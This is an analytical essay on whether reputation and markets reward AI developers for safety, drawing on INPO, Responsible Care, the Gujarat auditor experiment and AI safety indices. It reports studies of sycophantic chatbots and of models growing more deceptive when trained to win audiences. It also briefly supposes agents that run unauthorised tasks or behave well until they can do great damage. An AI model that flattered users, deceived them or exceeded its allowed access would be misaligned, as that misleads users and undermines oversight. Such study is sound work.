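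Widespread honesty and widespread cheating can each sustain themselves. Opportunists have a reason to keep a clean record if it leads to important work, but otherwise they may as well cheat. Honesty becomes more valuable to the individual as more of the group is honest, which is called positive frequency dependence.

A group can also lose its good name in a single bad period and never get it back. If an unusual temptation makes all the opportunists cheat once, their past may come to light whatever they do next, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but employers can't tell them from older members whose cheating is still secret. If the older members leave slowly, newcomers would wait so long for trust that they do better by cheating, and the next generation faces the same suspicion. A short crackdown doesn't help, because it ends before trust returns.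 Tirole calls this an example, as he had no general proof that reputations fall faster than they recover.

In another version, customers know only the firm's reputation, and the firm dismisses workers it catches doing poor work. A firm with a good reputation can charge more and share the profits with its workers, so they don't want to lose their jobs. A job at a firm with a bad reputation is worth less, so the threat of dismissal has less effect. The threat of exclusion could discipline the firms in an industry in the same way, as long as membership is valuable and someone identifies the firms that deserve to lose it.

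### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators did something like this after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal (2010).

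The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, and about two thirds of the inspectors were on loan from the industry, though not from the utility under inspection. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

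Customers never saw INPO's grades, so a good grade didn't win a utility extra business. It did bring congratulations at a dinner and cheaper insurance, because the utilities insured their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considered the grades when setting premiums. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and it would probably have lost its cover anyway.

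INPO also avoids the decline in checking that *Trust or Check?* describes, because it inspects on a fixed schedule, even after a long run of good grades. The utilities share the cost according to how many reactors they own, and each benefits when inspectors find a problem at another utility's plant.

INPO's members took the organization more seriously after the Peach Bottom case. From December 1984, inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep at work. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel that INPO convened condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

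The industry's performance improved greatly under this system. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. In the late 2000s, they ran more than 90% of the time. They also had fewer emergency shutdowns. However, every operator belonged to INPO, so we can't compare members with non-members, and government inspectors were at work throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

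### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies generally. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinions of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

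In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It included more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

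King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as one would expect, since they have the most to lose when the public turns against the industry. But firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to be members.

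Members didn't reduce their emissions faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between firms. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The data also don't cover accidents or worker safety.

The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990 the non-members improved faster than before, while the members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it helped the environment mainly by putting pressure on non-members.

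Responsible Care may still have protected chemical firms from the effects of each other's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. If members were no cleaner than other firms, the programme reassured outsiders more than its emissions results justified.

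INPO had advantages that the chemical association lacked. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also report a bad plant to the NRC, which had the power to close it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from well-informed outsiders, who could be regulators or independent certifiers.

The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, and an accident at one may hurt them all. But they compete for the same customers and have trade secrets to protect. The oil commission expected secrecy to make mutual inspection harder in the oil industry too. The White House Accord gives the developers auditors, but so far nobody has power like the NRC's to act on what those auditors find.

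### When the trait becomes a condition of entry

A nuclear utility with a good grade has little advantage over other utilities, since most of them have good grades too. It would still be in serious trouble if it stopped taking care. When all competitors share a trait, it gives none of them an advantage, but one that drops it can still face a large penalty.

Suppose the game in *Trust or Check?* lasts ten rounds, with revenue of 10, a safety cost of 2 and no fine. If everyone adopts and 30% of users check, a safe developer earns 8 and an unsafe one earns 7.3.

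| Share of developers that are safe | Safe developer's earnings above the industry average | What it would lose by becoming unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.7 |

A developer still earns more by staying safe as long as 30% of users keep checking, though the middle column alone might suggest otherwise. If only 10% check, a developer that drops the trait earns 9.1, a gain of 1.1.

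Investors appear to both reward and penalise companies for their conduct. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) examined news about the environmental conduct of listed American companies from 1980 to 2009. Share prices rose significantly after reports of responsible behaviour and fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. But investors react to news, and once all its competitors treat their waste properly, a factory no longer makes news by doing the same, only by stopping.

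The penalty for lacking a trait is largest when buyers refuse to deal with anyone without it, which they can rarely do until the trait is common. For example, a hospital that needs three bids for a contract can't require a safety audit that only one supplier has passed. Once six suppliers have passed, the hospital can require the audit. Suppliers that haven't passed it then can't bid, and passing no longer helps a supplier win the contract over the other bidders.

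In between, there may be a stage when suppliers have little reason to keep paying for the audit. For example, four suppliers may have passed it and competed away the extra price they could charge, while most hospitals still accept bids from suppliers that haven't passed. An insurer or regulator could move the market past this stage by requiring the audit before hospitals would. But compliance has to be hard to fake. Responsible Care was also a condition of entry, and firms that polluted more than their peers were especially likely to join.

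## When buyers reward the appearance of good values

Customers, insurers and others can only reward what they see, and companies that lack a value can often copy its outward signs. A dirty company could join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program as easily as a clean one, so membership told outsiders little about either. Some buyers don't even want the value, and may prefer a chatbot that praises them to one that tells them the truth.

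### When a signal is worth believing

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a visible sign separates good candidates from imitators only if it is harder for the imitators to acquire. His example is education. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers can't tell which is which. Less productive workers find school harder, so an amount of schooling y takes effort equivalent to y for them and only y/2 for productive workers. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

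A less productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 if y* is above 1. A productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if they learn nothing at school.

A schooling requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs them far more. Even productive workers can lose from signalling. At the lowest requirement that sorts workers, just over 1, productive workers keep about 1.5 after paying for school. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average, which is above 1.5 when more than half of workers are productive. A careful company may likewise spend a lot to prove that it isn't careless, which adds to its value overhead.

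For a safety mark such as a certificate to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, the extra business it brings must be worth more than the mark costs a careful company and less than it costs a careless one. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Extra business | Who gets the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | Only the careful company |
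| 2 | 3 | 5 | Both |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | Neither |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Only the careless company |

The last row looks perverse, but promises can easily work this way.

### Pledges, policies, certificates and tests

Any company can publish a safety pledge for almost nothing, but keeping one is expensive. A company that plans to break its pledge avoids that expense, so pledges cost honest companies more than dishonest ones unless somebody punishes the companies that break them.

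Suppose a pledge brings in $5 million of business and costs $4 million to keep, and a company caught breaking it loses $20 million. A company with no scruples gains $1 million by keeping the pledge. If its chance of getting caught is q, it expects to gain 5 − 20q million dollars by breaking the pledge. It will therefore keep the pledge if q is above 20% and break it if q is below 20%. When q is above 20%, buyers get the conduct they paid for, even though they still can't tell this company from one with real scruples.

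The leading AI developers have mostly changed their pledges openly. That is more honest than breaking them in secret, but buyers still don't get what the companies promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's change took effect on 24 February 2026, four days before Claude topped the download charts. Probably few of the people who downloaded Claude to support Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon had heard of the pledge the company had dropped that week.

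A ban on military work is another promise that costs a company nothing until someone offers it the work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has independent reviewers grade AI companies. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military AI as an emerging risk. The same four companies had previously had some kind of ban on military work.

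Published safety policies are somewhat more informative, because outsiders can check a policy that names specific tests and thresholds. But a rival can quickly copy most of the wording, and where laws such as New York's require every large developer to publish a framework, having one no longer sets a large developer apart.

Tests by outsiders come closest to meeting Spence's condition. A careful developer pays for the test, while a careless one also has to repair its system or accept a bad result. This difference shrinks if the developer can train its system on the test questions beforehand, keep bad results private, or look for a lenient tester.

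### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about lenient testers comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

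Plants wanted favourable reports, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work. This happened even though audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Reputation keeps sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's model, but here it brought dishonest auditors more business.

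Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

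Back-checks at plants under the old rules showed how inaccurate the audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading looks legal without looking suspiciously good, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

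Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If no auditor ever failed a clean reading, these figures imply that the share of violations auditors caught, which is the detection accuracy in the sign condition, rose from about 35% to 86%.

Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully at the plants they audited under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

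About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Without such penalties, truthful reports might not have reduced pollution.

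The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable however many back-checks there were. Random assignment wouldn't help if auditors earned too little to do the work, and well-paid auditors could still take bribes if nobody checked them.

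### Who chooses the people who check AI

Under the White House Accord, AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. Review by a board committee may stop managers from hiding a bad report, but it doesn't stop an auditor from writing a lenient one to keep the client. A company could want the truth and choose its auditor carefully, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from a company that had looked for a lenient one.

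The EU's AI Office and the nuclear industry's INPO can give bad grades more freely, because their income doesn't depend on pleasing each company they inspect. AIUC risks having to pay claims on agents that pass its audits, which gives it some of the same incentive to be accurate that Gujarat's auditors got from accuracy pay.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would work inside the companies, so they could see more than an auditor who receives a finished model and a set of documents. They might notice that a team had ignored a warning, or that a test had failed several times before it passed. But they would also depend on the company's staff for access and explanations, and might hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The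 Gujarat results are more encouraging, because auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed.

Letting in outside evaluators could be a believable signal of good values, because a developer with dangerous secrets has more to lose from being evaluated. But this works only if the evaluators can publish what they find and the company can't replace them for doing so. If each developer picks its own evaluators, pays them and approves their reports, a careless developer can make the same promise almost as easily as a careful one.

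Developers could copy the Gujarat system fairly directly by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. AI tests are easier to check than pollution readings because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the same model. The colleges typically measured a plant's smoke ten days after the auditor did, when it might really have changed.

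AI test results are harder to judge than a smoke reading, which is either above the limit or not. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive them. A second team also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, and probably far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI systems.

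### What the AI Safety Index measures

Buyers can already look up safety grades that AI developers didn't commission. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the US scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
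|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The other areas are current harms, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Information sharing has the most indicators, ten of the 37, and the three leading companies get their best grades there. They get their worst grades for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole. A developer can improve its information sharing by publishing documents it already has, but doing well on existential safety may require solving problems that nobody has solved.

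The index still measures more than appearances. Publishing test results gives outsiders more chances to find problems, which is riskier for a company with bad results. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A hospital that picks Anthropic over Google because of Anthropic's higher grade learns something about the two companies, but not which one's model makes fewer dangerous mistakes with patients.

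Scores and sales seem to go together at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores, and in April about a third of the businesses that Ramp tracks were paying each of them. But this may be because successful companies can afford more safety researchers and more people to write reports. The index also leaves out some popular suppliers, including MiniMax.

Changes in the grades would be a better test of whether customers care about the index than the grades themselves. In this edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If customers cared, Meta should have done better afterwards, and xAI worse, than their products and prices would predict. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and two large moves wouldn't prove much. Buyers may also never see the grades. Restaurants in Los Angeles had to put theirs in the window, but customers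 can sign up for Grok, xAI's chatbot, without learning that its developer got an F.

### When users prefer flattery

Better information helps honest competitors only if buyers want honesty. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what people want from a chatbot when they ask it for personal advice.

Researchers first measured how much chatbots flatter users. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

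Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

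People who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better. They trusted the flattering chatbot's abilities 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more than the critical one's. They were also 13% more willing to use it again, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations.

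In the sign condition, users who turn away from a chatbot that tells them they are wrong count as averse demand. If they outweigh the rest, an honest developer can't break even. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and recommend that regulators require audits for flattery before release.

The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to find the user's actions unacceptable, not with a neutral one. People may have disliked the scolding more than they liked the praise. A tactful adviser who pointed out the other person's side might have done as well as the flatterer. Participants also only said what they would do in the future, and nobody measured whether they came back or paid.

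We also don't know whether people wanted flattery or mistook it for honesty. Many participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that people said such things about as often whichever chatbot they had used. Someone who praises an adviser for being objective presumably wants objectivity. If so, part of the problem is that people don't notice the flattery, and their preferences might change if they did. Cheng and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

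Labeling replies as AI-written probably wouldn't be enough to protect people from flattery. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Users have rejected at least one flattering model. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began praising almost anything people told it. Users posted absurd examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Cheng and colleagues cite a BBC report whose headline called the updated chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic.

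OpenAI's account of the episode fits those experiments well. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People who tried the new version in small trials seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The update may have failed because so many people saw other people's conversations. A user may enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant, but less so after he learns that the chatbot says the same about ridiculous plans. The backlash is some evidence that preferences change when flattery becomes visible. But it removed only an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from before the update, along with ten other models, and found widespread flattery. OpenAI could keep its customers by returning to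 a level of flattery they hadn't noticed.

### Training models to win over an audience

A model trained on whatever audiences choose may pick up dishonest habits along with persuasive ones, even if its developers don't intend it. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by having models write sales pitches for electronic products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

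El and Zou used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, each a character played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the chosen versions. In one variant, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. Finally, GPT-4o checked about a thousand new messages for signs of deception and other harms.

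The table gives the results for text feedback. An even contest with the untrained version would give 50% in the third column.

| Arena | Model | Choices won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
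| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A sales pitch counted as "deceptive" if it misrepresented the product in a way that might break consumer law. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description gave no material. A campaign statement or post counted as deceptive if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. One post raised a reported death toll from 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements using populist language also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

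El and Zou's best-known figures are harder to interpret. In their abstract, the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same model and training method. Qwen was chosen 7.5 percentage points more often than in an even contest, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%.

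Success and deception didn't always rise together, either. Qwen became more deceptive in sales while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama won more attention on social media while inventing fewer numbers.

The deception that GPT-4o detected also can't explain most of the models' success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about three in a thousand. Even if each extra misleading pitch raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, together they would account for less than 0.2 percentage points of a gain of nearly 6. For Qwen on social media, by the same calculation, detected deception accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain. A seller could therefore discard the dishonest messages and keep most of the benefit, if the checks catch most of the dishonesty. The checks may miss exaggeration that is hard to prove false, such as one pitch's claim of "high-quality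 materials".

The most serious limitation is that GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience, and it may favour writing that resembles its own. El and Zou addressed this with a small test in which people compared pairs of Llama's sales pitches and preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices. El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media. When they repeated the main experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar facts, populism and misrepresentation in sales still increased. On average, however, disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

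The simulation may become more realistic as people let AI systems shop for them, because real sellers would then be writing for models. OpenAI already limits one use of the technique. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini to win elections, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted their sales and social media jobs.

### Do experts and long relationships correct this?

The simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* never received what they bought. A real customer who orders a silicone watch case and gets one made of something else can return it and avoid the seller in future, which is how the reputation premium keeps sellers honest. El and Zou point out that real users could also use outside knowledge and punish invented facts. Cheng and colleagues' participants had only one conversation with the chatbot, so they couldn't learn from the consequences either. Perhaps some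 would have trusted it less after losing a friend by following its advice.

Nobody seems to have tested this by following users for months. The GPT-4o episode offers a little support. Expert testers had doubts about the update that didn't show up in ordinary users' ratings, and OpenAI rolled it back after millions of people had used it. Programmers can spot false praise even more easily, because broken code soon fails when they run it.

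Users have much less evidence for judging personal advice. A man who doesn't apologise to his sister never finds out what would have happened if he had. If she stops calling, he may blame her, especially if the chatbot agrees with him. Honesty in personal advice is therefore close to a credence quality, one that buyers can't judge even after use, and long use of a chatbot that flatters him could make him more dependent on it.

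A company that buys a chatbot for its employees may choose better, because it loses money when they make mistakes and isn't the one being flattered. But a buyer's expertise and experience don't help when it profits from a false answer. The Gujarat plants knew more about their own pollution than anyone else and could rehire the same auditor for three years, and they used both advantages to buy false reports.

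## When harm falls on outsiders or speed wins the market

The smoke from Gujarat's factories mostly harmed people who neither hired the auditors nor bought the factories' products. Customers may know what a company does and still have little reason to leave if the harm falls on someone else. Their reaction can also be too small to matter when the company would gain enormously by being first. The most dangerous risks from AI involve both problems.

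### What companies lose when they harm outsiders

A listed company's share price usually falls when news of its misconduct breaks. Part of the fall reflects the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors expect. Economists treat the rest as a *reputational penalty*, the profit the company will lose because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less. If a company's value drops by $30 million and investors expect those costs to be $5 million, the reputational penalty is $25 million.

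Companies that deceive their investors suffer a large reputational penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and found that the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined polluters. Their share prices also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, so investors apparently didn't expect them to lose much business.

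Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison, among companies that British financial authorities had penalised. On average, the companies' shares lost nearly nine times the value of the penalty, but the reputational losses were confined to companies that had wronged their own customers or investors. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with people mainly avoiding companies that might cheat them.

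Flammer's finding that share prices fall after reports of environmental harm fits this pattern, since investors may have expected fines. A careful factory can still gain an advantage over a dirty one, but that advantage depends more on regulators than on customers.

### Who pays for an ethical label

Some customers do pay to protect strangers. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain. The two most popular bulk coffees carried either a Fair Trade label, a promise of better terms for growers, or a generic label with no such promise. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

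The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, so revenue rose by about 8%. Sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, which cut revenue by about 24%. Buyers of both coffees seemed to like the label when it was free, but only buyers of the more expensive one were willing to pay extra for it.

People promise more than this in surveys. *The Elusive Green Consumer* (White, Hardisty and Habib, 2019) cites a survey in which 65% of people said they wanted to buy from brands that promote sustainability, but only about 26% did. A company that planned around the 65% figure could make an expensive mistake. Suppose its overhead is 3% of revenue, detection accuracy is 0.7, and customers who care spend 20% more. By the sign condition, its net advantage would be 6.1% if 65% of demand rewarded it, but only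 0.6% if 26% did.

Coffee is also an easy case because the extra cost is small and each bag sends a little money to a grower, so the buyer can feel that she has helped someone. A customer who chooses a safer AI developer can't identify anyone she has saved from harm.

### One customer's share of a catastrophe

Suppose the yearly chance of a global catastrophe would fall by one in a thousand (an invented figure) if everyone bought from careful AI developers. A customer who provides a millionth of the industry's revenue could then lower that chance by about one in a billion by choosing them. If people value their own lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use, her choice is worth one cent a year to her and $80 million a year to the world's eight billion people.

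She may still choose the careful developer because she cares about everyone else. But the customers who bought the labelled coffee were moved by the same concern, and many of them stopped buying it when the price went up. The others would need a reason that affects them directly.

Very large buyers have more at stake. A bank that provides 1% of the industry's revenue could lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a catastrophe would cost the bank $100 billion, that reduction is worth $1 million a year. Governments have the most reason to care, since they buy on behalf of everyone they govern. In the Pentagon dispute, however, the government used its influence against the limits a supplier had set.

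Customers who value safety may still fail to reward developers for sharing safety techniques. A developer that publishes a new technique reduces the risk from its rivals' systems as well as its own. Customers get that protection whichever developer they use, so they have no selfish reason to pay the one that published it. If they favour whichever developer seems safest, they give developers a reason to keep their techniques secret.

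### Where buyers' interests overlap with the world's

A system that is unsafe for the world may also be unreliable for its buyer. An AI agent that secretly uses a company's computers for an unauthorised task runs up the company's bill, and the behaviour may be an early sign that the system would pursue its own ends on a larger scale. A developer that can show its agents don't do this should win business even from customers who never think about catastrophes.

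The overlap is real, but it covers some dangers much better than others.

| Failure | Who gets hurt | Do buyers want it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's files | The buyer | Yes |
| An agent runs unauthorised tasks on the buyer's computers | The buyer first, perhaps others later | Yes |
| An agent attacks another company while doing its job | Mostly outsiders | Somewhat, if they fear lawsuits |
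| A model helps its user build a weapon | Outsiders | No, this user wants the help |
| A model behaves well until it can do great damage | Everyone | No, they see nothing wrong until too late |

Even when buyers want safety, they want less of it than the world needs. A company that loses $10,000 when an agent misbehaves will pay at most $10,000 to prevent it, even if the same fault could cost outsiders millions. The agent's developer can often satisfy the company cheaply by blocking only the misbehaviour that customers complain about. If the underlying tendency remains, the system may look more reliable but be almost as dangerous.

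Better evidence alone can't close this gap. Perhaps only a few hundred people could judge a technical argument that an advanced system is safe, but customers could rely on a government institute to do it, just as they already rely on experts to certify aircraft and medicines. But if hardly anyone will pay for protection against a catastrophe, even perfectly accurate detection produces very little reward.

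### A race in which the first takes everything

Customers have even less influence when developers race for something worth far more than ordinary sales. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two developers that must complete the same number of steps to win a large prize, such as dominance of a market. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe one skips them and moves s times as fast, but with probability p its shortcuts cause a disaster and it loses everything.

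If one developer is faster, it takes the whole prize. Developers that finish together share it. The model counts income per unit of time, so winning s times sooner is worth s times as much. If a prize won at the safe speed is worth 1 and ordinary income is too small to matter, a developer can expect:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

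Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p)/2. This simplifies to:

p > 1 − 1/s

But developers copy whoever is doing better, and safety spreads this way only if it pays against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. The top row of the table must then add up to more than the bottom row, which means:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When the risk of disaster is between the two limits, all developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners. If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the limits are 33% and 78%. In simulations with 100 developers, unsafe development took over when the risk was 60%, and safe development took over when it was 90%.

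A small lead is nearly as tempting as a large one. A developer that gains two weeks a year by skipping precautions is about 4% faster, and the limits are then 4% and 68%. The upper limit stays high because the winner takes everything, even with a narrow lead.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave developers alone when the risk is below the lower limit, because developers then earn more on average if they all move fast. This measure of welfare leaves out any harm to the public, and counting it could make safe development better for society even when the risk is much lower than 33%.

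If the prize in the race is a million steps away instead of a hundred, ordinary income matters more than the prize, and a developer loses that income whenever someone catches it cutting corners. Unsafe developers then become rare if the chance of getting caught or of having a disaster is high enough. This is much closer to Klein and Leffler's model, in which a seller stays honest to protect its future sales.

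### What customers would have to change

Customers don't influence who gets the prize in this model. The table below shows what would happen if they did, again assuming that unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast. Only the first row is Han and colleagues' result, and the other rows use the same arithmetic with different assumptions.

| What a safe developer gets if its rival cuts corners | Risk of disaster above which safety spreads |
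|---|---|
| None of the prize | 78% |
| All ordinary sales during the race, but none of the prize | 76% |
| The whole prize if its rival has a disaster | 54% |
| A third of the prize in any case | 52% |
| Half of the prize in any case | 33% |

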